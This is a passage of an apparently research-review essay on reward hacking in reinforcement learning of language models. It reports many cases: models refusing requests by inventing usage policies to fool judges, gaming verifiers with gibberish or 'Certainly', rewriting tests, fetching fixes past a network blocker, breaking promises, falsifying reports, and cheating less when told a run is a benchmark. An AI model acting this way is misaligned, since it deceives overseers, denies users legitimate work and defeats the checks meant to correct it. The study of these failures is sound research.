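A strong judge can also apply a bad rubric correctly. To see whether this had happened, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the original model with answers from the model trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

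On a seven-point scale, training raised the completeness of answers by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Average length grew 2.8 times.

The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so adding material was often the surest way to score. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a model with rebalanced rubrics.

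The strong judge did not improve the rubric, which is also part of the verifier. The judge was fairly precise, but the rubric had poor coverage. The 15–21% figure includes only mistakes in applying the rubric, so it excludes answers that met the criteria but were still worse. The stronger judge still reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions.

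Researchers can also overestimate a judge's strength. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general instructions, using judges that either did or did not reason before scoring. Models trained under the non-reasoning judges soon began to get lower scores from a stronger reference model, gpt-oss-120b. Models trained under the reasoning judges learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note approving of the refusal. This fooled both the judges and the reference model, whose very high scores made the judges look strong.

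The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues might have similar blind spots. They found that it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but they tested this on ordinary answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to score well with a judge.

### More accurate verifiers that are easier to hack

If weak verifiers cause hacking, adding a gap to a sound mathematics verifier should produce hacking in mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, did this by accident. (They later retitled the study *From Accuracy to Robustness*.)

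The researchers began with programs that use fixed rules to compare a model's final answer with the known one. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected about 14% of correct answers. A program might, for example, treat "180 minutes" and "3 hours" as different answers. So the researchers had a small AI model recheck every answer the programs rejected.

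Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.1% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the rules alone, and 58.3% when trained with an off-the-shelf AI checker of 1.5 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the checker to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the checker now recognized 62% of the correct ones instead of 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

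The rewards from this more accurate checker, mentioned earlier, diverged from a stronger judge's after about 450 iterations. The model had begun to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The checker accepted these answers, and accuracy collapsed.

A fixed set of answers contains mistakes that existing models make, but training can lead a model to kinds of answer that the set doesn't include. Testing the checkers on deliberate attacks gave a better warning. Of six kinds of attack that Huang and colleagues highlight, five worked more often on the fine-tuned checker than on the off-the-shelf one. When wrong answers began with a misleading phrase, such as an assurance that the answer was correct, the fine-tuned checker accepted 35% of them and the off-the-shelf checker accepted 22%. Gibberish was the exception. The fine-tuned checker accepted it 11%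 of the time, compared with 21% for the off-the-shelf one, but the model still used gibberish when training against the fine-tuned checker. The model never exploited the off-the-shelf checker in training, even though that checker had many of the same gaps. With only one run for each checker, we can't tell how much of that difference was chance.

### Why models tolerate random errors

Some experiments seem to show that verifier errors hardly matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted some test results. When they reversed the results for up to 20% of groups of answers, average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of what the model achieved when trained with correct results. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.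 These estimates are rough, and at 20% the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The reason lies in how the training algorithm uses rewards. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and makes each one more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. Let A be an answer's score relative to the group. If the verifier reverses every result in the group, good answers look bad by exactly as much as they should look good, so A becomes −A. If this happens at random with probability p, the average is

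(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With 20% of groups reversed, the average update is 60% of its normal size but still points in the right direction. With 40% reversed, it falls to 20%, and with 50%, to zero. Random errors of this kind therefore slow training without training the model to do anything else. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no wrong answer reliably earned a reward.

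Plesner and colleagues point out that these experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. The results were worse when they replaced the tests with an AI judge that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when trained on real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it later fell to 0.652 while the rewards from the judge rose. This resembles reward hacking, but they ran each judge only once and did not identify what the model was exploiting.

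### Why systematic errors are different

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built specific mistakes into a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters for 500 steps. With a correct verifier, both went from about 20% accuracy to 90%. Random errors only delayed this improvement, as Plesner and colleagues would expect.

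Systematically rejecting correct answers also only delayed learning, even in extreme cases. One verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, and the larger one learned to confuse the detector by repeating English words. Both could then go on learning arithmetic.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. One verifier accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly", and the model learned to begin with that word. Nearly every response then earned the full reward, so the verifier no longer favored correct answers. The model still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy leveled off below what it reached with a correct verifier.

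When the rewarded word was "python" instead, accuracy fell almost to zero. The model wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, rather than just inserting the word into its usual working. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to the behavior that accompanied each one. They tested many short phrases and found that the outcome depended mostly on how often a phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse when they accompanied wrong answers and usually to a plateau when they accompanied correct ones. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear. The same kind of verifier error can therefore be harmless or cause collapse depending on the starting model,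 as we would expect from the pretrained-prior explanation.

The verifier's error rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced the trained models' accuracy. One verifier accepted wrong answers close enough to the correct one, whether too high or too low. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept errors in only one direction, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models ended up less accurate. The models probably learned to err consistently in the accepted direction.

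In their multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues also found that the verifier's error rate mattered less than how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. They varied both over an eightfold range. The number of problems explained 43% of the variation in how training changed the odds of a hack, and the error rate explained 12%. The hack of listing the trains is similarly broad, since it works on every one of Helff and colleagues' puzzles.

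### An exact reward and seven degraded ones

Researchers would like to identify dangerous verifiers before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* proposes a measure called selection error for this and tests it where a program can calculate the true reward exactly.

The model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and there were 124,416 possible combinations. A computer can check all of them, so the researchers could work out exactly which features determined each decision. An explanation got full marks for citing those features and no others.

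Selection error is the probability that, given two explanations whose true scores differ, a verifier ranks the worse one higher. A tie counts as half an error. A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and a coin toss has 0.5.

Suppose three features determine a decision. One explanation cites two of the three and nothing else, which gives it a true score of 0.8. Another cites all three plus five irrelevant ones, which gives it a true score of about 0.55. A "sufficiency" verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. It gives the padded explanation a full score and the better one a lower score, which is a selection error.

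This measure suits training algorithms that compare answers within a group. If a verifier scores every answer 0.3 too low, it still ranks them correctly and the updates don't change.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against seven kinds of degraded verifier. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

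| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency (ignores irrelevant features) | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall (rewards citing relevant features, without penalizing others) | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only (ignores the reasons) | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Random misreading of 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse (confuses similar features) | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
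| Outdated copy of the access rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score was 0.940 at the end, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing 7.5 of the ten features on average late in training, up from 6.0. In the second run, the number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6.

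The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency verifier. It checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision, which the model almost always did. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the answers in the group got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those steps. Runs with the same number of steps can therefore get different doses of training.

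To account for this, the researchers multiplied selection error, s, by u, the share of steps in which the answers got different rewards. The loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

loss ≈ b · s · u,

with b = 1.81 for verifiers that tend to score answers too high and 0.77 for those that tend to score them too low. Overly generous verifiers were therefore about 2.3 times as harmful for the same amount of wrong ranking.

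Random misreading did more harm here than random errors did in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, perhaps partly because the verifier could misread each of the ten features separately. If it misreads each feature 15% of the time, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading. A 15% error rate can therefore mean very different things depending on what the verifier gets wrong.

In ten further sufficiency runs with different software and other changes to the set-up, the loss was positive in all ten and statistically clear in seven. It was smaller than in the original runs, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

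One of their checks showed that the starting model matters. The score of Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, fell by only 0.017 after training against the sufficiency verifier. When more supervised fine-tuning first raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the same training lowered it by 0.087.

### What small models and short runs can show

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most runs lasted between 150 and 500 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. The positive results still show that a gap in the verifier can cause hacking when the starting model and the number of steps stay the same, and a larger model or a longer run would not obviously remove the incentive to hack.

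The negative results are harder to extend to longer training and more capable models. The gap that Helff and colleagues found appeared only halfway through training, so a line that stayed flat for a few hundred steps under Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge might not stay flat for 10,000. A judge that is strong for a 7-billion-parameter model may also be weak for a frontier model, which can produce more convincing wrong answers.

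Helff and colleagues' tests of released models suggest the same. GPT-5 mini listed examples on none of 1,000 puzzles at its low reasoning setting, on 32 at medium and on more than 80 at high. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule by naming particular cars instead of particular trains. OpenAI has not fully described how it trained these models, so the tests don't show which verifier, if any, caused the habit.

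The sizes of the effects are even less certain. Most of these researchers chose or built verifiers with obvious gaps, and one loss shrank by more than half when the same team changed its software. Gaps that occur naturally may matter less. According to Li and colleagues, Zhang compared leaky coding test suites with hardened ones, and the results suggested that the base model already produced the wrong programs that the trained model wrote. On the other hand, none of the models in the puzzle, arithmetic or rubric experiments could edit its tests or search a repository for the answer, as a frontier coding agent often can.

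The experiments also don't show how much of the difference between coding and chat comes from verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak judge and produced a lot of hacking without any code, so a conversational setting doesn't prevent hacking by itself. To explain why chat models seem to hack less, we would need to know how good their verifiers are and how long developers train against them.

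## Experiments and comparisons that change the amount of reinforcement learning

An experiment to test the dose explanation would keep the verifier the same and change the amount of reinforcement learning. The closest studies so far compare models before and after reinforcement learning, or at a few points in one run. They rarely measure the verifiers, and other parts of the training often change too.

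### Four pairs of models before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can get a high score in an unintended way. In one, the model handles customer service for a software company and should end each conversation by sharing a link for rating it. Another model plays either a friendly customer or a belligerent one, and the gaming rate is how much more often the first model leaves out the link for the belligerent customer than for the friendly one. In a sales setting, an agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another setting, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. In two multiple-choice settings, the model is told that a wrong or misaligned answer will get a high score.

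The other three settings involve coding or a command line. Two use programming problems in which one test expects a wrong output, so a model can pass every test only by writing incorrect code. In the third, the model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task is empty. The checking program accepts any answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

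The researchers compared four pairs of open models, from DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and Olmo. The second model in each pair had gone through reasoning training, which included RLVR on mathematics and coding problems. In every pair, the second model gamed its tasks more often than the first, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest for Olmo, whose first model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. That first model may have picked up some of their habits before reinforcement learning began.

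On average, gaming rose by 43% in the non-coding settings. This increase is the study's best evidence for the dose explanation, which predicts that gaming will spread to tasks outside training. A gap in a coding test can reward only code that exploits it, not behavior such as hiding a rating link from an angry customer.

Weak verifiers could still be the original source of the gaming if it spread from coding tasks with bad tests. Some of the models had also been trained against reward models on a broader range of requests, and those reward models may have given similar tricks high scores. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from hacks rewarded in training and how much from the style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

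Part of the increase may come from longer reasoning. All six models that the researchers tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. A model's training is the same at both settings, so the amount of reinforcement learning can't explain that difference. But the two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning turned off, so more reasoning doesn't always lead to more gaming.

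In the coding settings, gaming rose by 301% on average. All three explanations predict a larger rise there, because much of the models' reinforcement learning used coding problems, the tests for those problems often have gaps, and pretraining may supply more usable tricks for code than for conversation.

The difference between 301% and 43% is also less striking than it looks, because a relative increase depends heavily on the starting rate. For example, going from 2% to 8% is a 300% increase but only 6 percentage points, while going from 40% to 57% is a 43% increase and 17 points. Some of the models also had trouble making any progress on the task with the empty file before reasoning training, and a model that can't get that far can't hack, so some of the rise in hacking on coding tasks reflects greater competence.

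### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Thaman measured hack rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a 23-fold difference. The two models have the same pretraining, but R1-Zero used about twenty times as many GPU hours after it. At first sight, this is the strongest published evidence that more reinforcement learning causes more misbehavior.

The samples were small, however. Thaman gave each model ten instances of each of four kinds of task, 40 in total, plus 35 chains of linked tasks. One hack in 40 instances would be 2.5%, so a rate of 0.6% only makes sense if Thaman counted something smaller than an instance. Each kind of task has six steps, so scoring every step separately would give 240 results, or 275 with the chains. The published confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, fit roughly 2 and 38 hacks out of 275.

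The rates for the separate kinds of task don't fit these numbers. Thaman lists 0.4% to 0.8% for V3, but with about 70 results for each kind, a single hack would be more than 1%, so those rates are not reliable. The overall difference between the two models is too large to be due to chance. Even if each instance and each chain counted only once, R1-Zero's rate would mean about ten hacks in 75. If the two models hacked at the same rate, a split of ten to none would occur less than once in 500 comparisons.

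The cause of the difference is harder to establish, because R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3 but also had none of V3's training as an assistant. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason.

DeepSeek-R1 is a partial check because it had both heavy reinforcement learning and assistant training. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, R1 gamed its tasks 56% more often than V3, far less than a factor of 23. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different tests and R1's own reinforcement learning took less than half as many GPU hours as R1-Zero's. But it suggests that much of R1-Zero's hack rate comes from its lack of assistant training. Running R1 on Thaman's tasks would test this more directly.

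Thaman also found that OpenAI's reasoning models hacked more often than GPT-4o. The rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o, 6.8% for o1, 7.1% for o3-mini, 8.4% for o4-mini and 11.8% for o3. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning between o1 and o3, so these rates fit the explanation that more reinforcement learning leads to more hacking, but the models also differ in size and ability.

Thaman also hardened the test environment, for instance by keeping files with precomputed answers out of the agents' reach and checking each step. The average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a drop of 87.7%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. The models received no further training, so the result shows how much hacking depends on opportunity at the time of the test. It doesn't show what the models would have learned if they had trained in the hardened environment.

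### Checkpoints from OpenAI's o3

Comparing saved copies, or checkpoints, from a single run avoids many of these problems, because they all have the same pretraining. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared four checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader (their word for the verifier) rewarded, even against the wishes of users or OpenAI.

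A model that follows its users' preferences and one that follows its grader's behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers gave the model false beliefs about what the grader and users prefer when there is no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in Python code. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts in which the grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If the first copy uses double quotes much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

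The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and another party's, because when the researchers described only one party's preference in early trials, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoints were more likely than the early ones to side with the grader against each of the other three parties. The pairings without the grader changed less. The late checkpoints were therefore probably not just better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected every pairing. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on longer agentic exercises.

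A second experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but its coding task then turns out to be impossible without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the odds twofold early in training and nearly seventyfold later. On a test about falsifying reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and similarly large at the late one.

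These figures show that training changed how much the model's honesty depended on the grader, which is closer to a motive for hacking than to a hack rate. They don't show that promise-breaking itself became more common. Without any invented documents, the early checkpoint also broke its promise well over 40% of the time, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more honest under both conditions.

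On another set of tests, Højmark and colleagues report explicit reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of responses, and the rate barely differed between the early and late checkpoints. Whether the increase appears therefore depends on what researchers measure. The evidence also comes from one run of one model, although the researchers cite a similar finding from Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 developed more unspoken reasoning about graders during training.

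The experiment keeps pretraining fixed and changes the amount of reinforcement learning, as a test of the dose explanation requires. However, it does not show how often o3's verifiers accepted hacks, and it includes no comparison run with better verifiers. Another result in the same study suggests that verifier quality matters. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had trained two open models on coding tasks in which they could earn full reward by editing the tests. In a choice between two ways of building a list in Python, gpt-oss-120b's average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. Kimi K2.5's average shift rose from 2 points to 15. Rewarding hacks can therefore produce the change that Højmark and colleagues saw in o3, and OpenAI's coding environments are known to have rewarded some hacks.

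### Instructions against reward hints

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of the same o3 run. The prompt asks for one kind of number, such as an even one, but includes metadata hinting that the other kind will earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one under several wordings of the instructions. The late checkpoint didn't follow the hint when the field was named "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt.

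The late checkpoint decoded a version of the hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt described doing so as misaligned or included a warning that a person would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

OpenAI gave o3 safety training between the late checkpoint and release, and the released version followed the hint less often despite having had more training in total. Total training is therefore a poor guide to misbehavior, because some training discourages it. The result is still consistent with the dose explanation if "dose" means only capabilities training, since the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one.

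Readers of the post debated whether safety training had removed the habit or only hidden it. One reply argued that o3 had partly learned to recognize alignment tests, and pointed out that the released model still hacks in ordinary use. If safety training only hid the habit, comparisons of released models will understate what heavy reinforcement learning does.

### A coding agent with and without a hack blocker

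Alibaba's Qwen team changed both the amount of training and the available hacks while developing a coding model. Its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on bugs from real software repositories. The team first removed links and labels that would have led the model to the later fix in a repository's history.

These precautions were not enough later in training. The model began to reconnect the repository to GitHub, download a fresh copy or fetch the history with other tools. The team responded by blocking any command that combined a link to a repository with a tool for accessing the network, and telling the model that the action was prohibited. It could not cut off the network entirely, because a coding agent needs it to install software and read documentation.

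The report plots the model's score on SWE-bench Verified during training, with and without this blocker. As the model became more capable, it learned to retrieve the correct fixes if the blocker was absent. When the team read through the attempts the model made with the blocker in place, they found that hacking had almost disappeared. As training continued, the model took on longer tasks, and its average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130.

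We would expect this pattern if hacking requires both a gap and enough training for the model to find it. The original precautions worked for a while, and a short run might have made them look sufficient. If a large amount of training were enough by itself, the long run with the blocker should have led to widespread hacking, but it did not.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The curves show benchmark scores, which combine fixes the model wrote itself with ones it copied, and the team doesn't report the hack rate at each step. The blocker also made the main hack impossible, so the hack's absence doesn't show that the model was no longer inclined to try it. The team could test this by running the model trained with the blocker in an environment without it and counting how often the model looked for the fix.

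### Newer models that cheat less

Developers have kept increasing reinforcement learning from one generation of models to the next, but hacking has not risen every time, which suggests that the amount of reinforcement learning alone does not explain it. On Thaman's tasks, the hacking rate rose from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic said Claude 3.7 wrote code for specific tests at least partly because training had rewarded it for doing so. If so, weak verifiers caused at least part of the rise from Claude 3.5 to 3.7.

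Thaman treats Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less focused on reasoning than Sonnet 3.7, and concludes that more reasoning-focused models hack more at every developer. But Sonnet 4.5 is the later model, and Thaman gives no figures for how much reinforcement learning either model received. If the Claude models are ordered by release date instead, their results count against the explanation that more reinforcement learning causes more misbehavior.

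In June 2026, METR measured a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate of any model in a comparison by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The two results come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend, but they make a steady rise in cheating with each generation look unlikely.

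Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents running on 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan lists 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon.

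The amount of reinforcement learning alone could explain this range only if Google had used far more of it on Gemini 3.8 Flash than OpenAI used on GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems unlikely. The exact rates deserve some caution. If Gray Swan ran each scenario five times, 0.8% is one run out of 125. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. It counted a case where an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is closer to recklessness than to gaming a score.

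Falling hack rates don't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because developers changed other things at the same time. The Qwen team blocked hacks as it discovered them, and OpenAI gave o3 safety training after the run that made it so attentive to rewards. Liu and Hu (2026), who compiled what 13 of Anthropic's model cards disclose about reward hacking, describe a system in which the company's best current model monitors the training of the next one. Repairing verifiers and training against hacking can lower hack rates even if the added reinforcement learning would have raised them on its own. Successive releases are therefore good evidence that the amount of reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of hacking, but they provide little evidence of how large its effect is.

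The decline may also be smaller than it looks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was still finding cheating in all its capability evaluations in July 2026, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. Those tests predate the releases of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't contradict Gray Swan's results.

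Newer models may have become better at recognizing tests, which would be more worrying. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the improvement was in environments with one obvious, planted way to cheat. Fable 5.2 seemed to exploit weak graders and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5 did, and it still cheated on one task with flawed scoring but no planted trap.

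peralice then took an environment on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

| Cheating rate | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the added line, the newer version cheated only two-fifths less than the older one, although it looks more than seven times as honest with the line.

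## Whether the base model already produced the hacks

Reinforcement learning may simply have selected hacks that the base model already tried fairly often, but it also had to help the model discover any that the base model almost never tried. The evidence for selection is stronger for ordinary bugs than for deliberate tampering.

### Training on leaky tests and on better ones

Zhang ran the most careful study of ordinary bugs, training pairs of models on the same 250 short Python tasks. One model in each pair was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task. The other had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests per task instead. Both started from the same model and trained for 400 steps. Zhang trained five pairs from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and repeated the design with two other small models.

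Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the measurements and thresholds before seeing the data. One question was whether training with the original, weaker tests left models worse at programming. On 292 tasks outside the training set, the pass rate of Qwen models trained with the better tests was only 0.20 percentage points higher than that of models trained with the original tests. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points, half the loss Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

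In other preregistered analyses, Zhang examined where wrong code earned rewards. A rewarded program counted as a false positive if it failed the extra tests. On tasks that the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the Qwen models' rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Results were similar for the other two models.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
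|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leaks found before training and rewarded false positives (preregistered) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Gap in false positives between leaky and other tasks, in percentage points (preregistered) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of false positives that were real bugs (exploratory) | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The last row is exploratory, so it deserves less weight. Zhang got the Qwen figure by going through all 2,821 false positives. The true share of real bugs could plausibly be from 36% to 61%, because the bugs cluster in certain tasks. Many of the other programs failed because the extra tests were faulty. In a task about the longest run of capital letters, for example, the extra tests expected 0 for "Aaa", when the right answer is 1. An earlier version of the audit, which allowed for fewer of these faults, put the share of real bugs at 69%.

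If training had taught the models to exploit the original tests, false positives should have become a larger share of rewarded programs. For the Qwen models, that share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. A preregistered follow-up trained the other two models for 800 steps and found no increase either, although for Llama it would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

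Training did have opportunities to reinforce wrong code. The algorithm compared programs in groups of eight. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive.

Zhang then ran an exploratory check of whether the untrained models already made the same errors, using 11 tasks on which false positives kept appearing. On nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. However, in an audit, Zhang attributed most or all of the failures on five of the 11 tasks to faulty tests, ambiguous instructions or slow but correct code. Without those five, the same pattern appears on five of the remaining six tasks, so the finding still holds but rests on fewer tasks.

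Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching new ones. Even "selected" may be too strong, because about the same share of the programs written during training passed the extra tests whichever tests supplied the reward. That share was roughly 50% for Qwen and 35% to 37% for the other two models. Removing the reward for wrong code therefore hardly reduced how much of it the models wrote. They were probably making mistakes they didn't know how to avoid. Zhang searched the false positives for signs of deliberate hacking and found none.

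The constant share also fits the formula for KL-penalized training, and when gaps differ from task to task, a model has no common trick to carry from one task to another. Zhang makes no claims about larger models, longer tasks or much longer training.

### A trace of cheating in the fine-tuning data

A small change to the starting model had a much larger effect in Countdown-Code, where a model can rewrite the test instead of solving an arithmetic puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini for fine-tuning and, as developers often do, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

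Immediately after fine-tuning on this data, the models almost never hacked. Several began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96% of attempts. Without the fine-tuning, the same model had not learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The hacking depended on the roughly 190 examples of hacks in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers removed them and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

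Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in a smaller set of 2,000 examples. The table gives approximate hack rates after the same reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | 5% of examples are hacks | 10% or 20% are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |

For Llama, a larger share of hacks in the fine-tuning examples only made hacking start sooner. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had reached a hacking rate of about 60% without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on mostly honest examples may have protected it from hacking.

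These results support part of the pretrained-prior explanation, since a behavior too rare to notice before reinforcement learning determined how the model behaved afterward. But the model learned that behavior in fine-tuning, not pretraining. The weak test also did harm at both stages, by letting the hacks into the fine-tuning data and then by rewarding them during reinforcement learning.

The fine-tuning data may also explain why the models hacked in different ways. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no hacks, couldn't combine four numbers to make 57, it took a sum that came to 175, called this the closest it could get, and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, rewrote the test, which is further from an honest failure than changing the target. Perhaps a model can easily discover by chance that it can change the target but usually needs an example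 before it rewrites the test, though two models are too few to establish that.

### How readily different models hack

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, also found it hard to get models to discover hacks. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and hints about how to exploit them. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the tests missed, much like those in Zhang's study.

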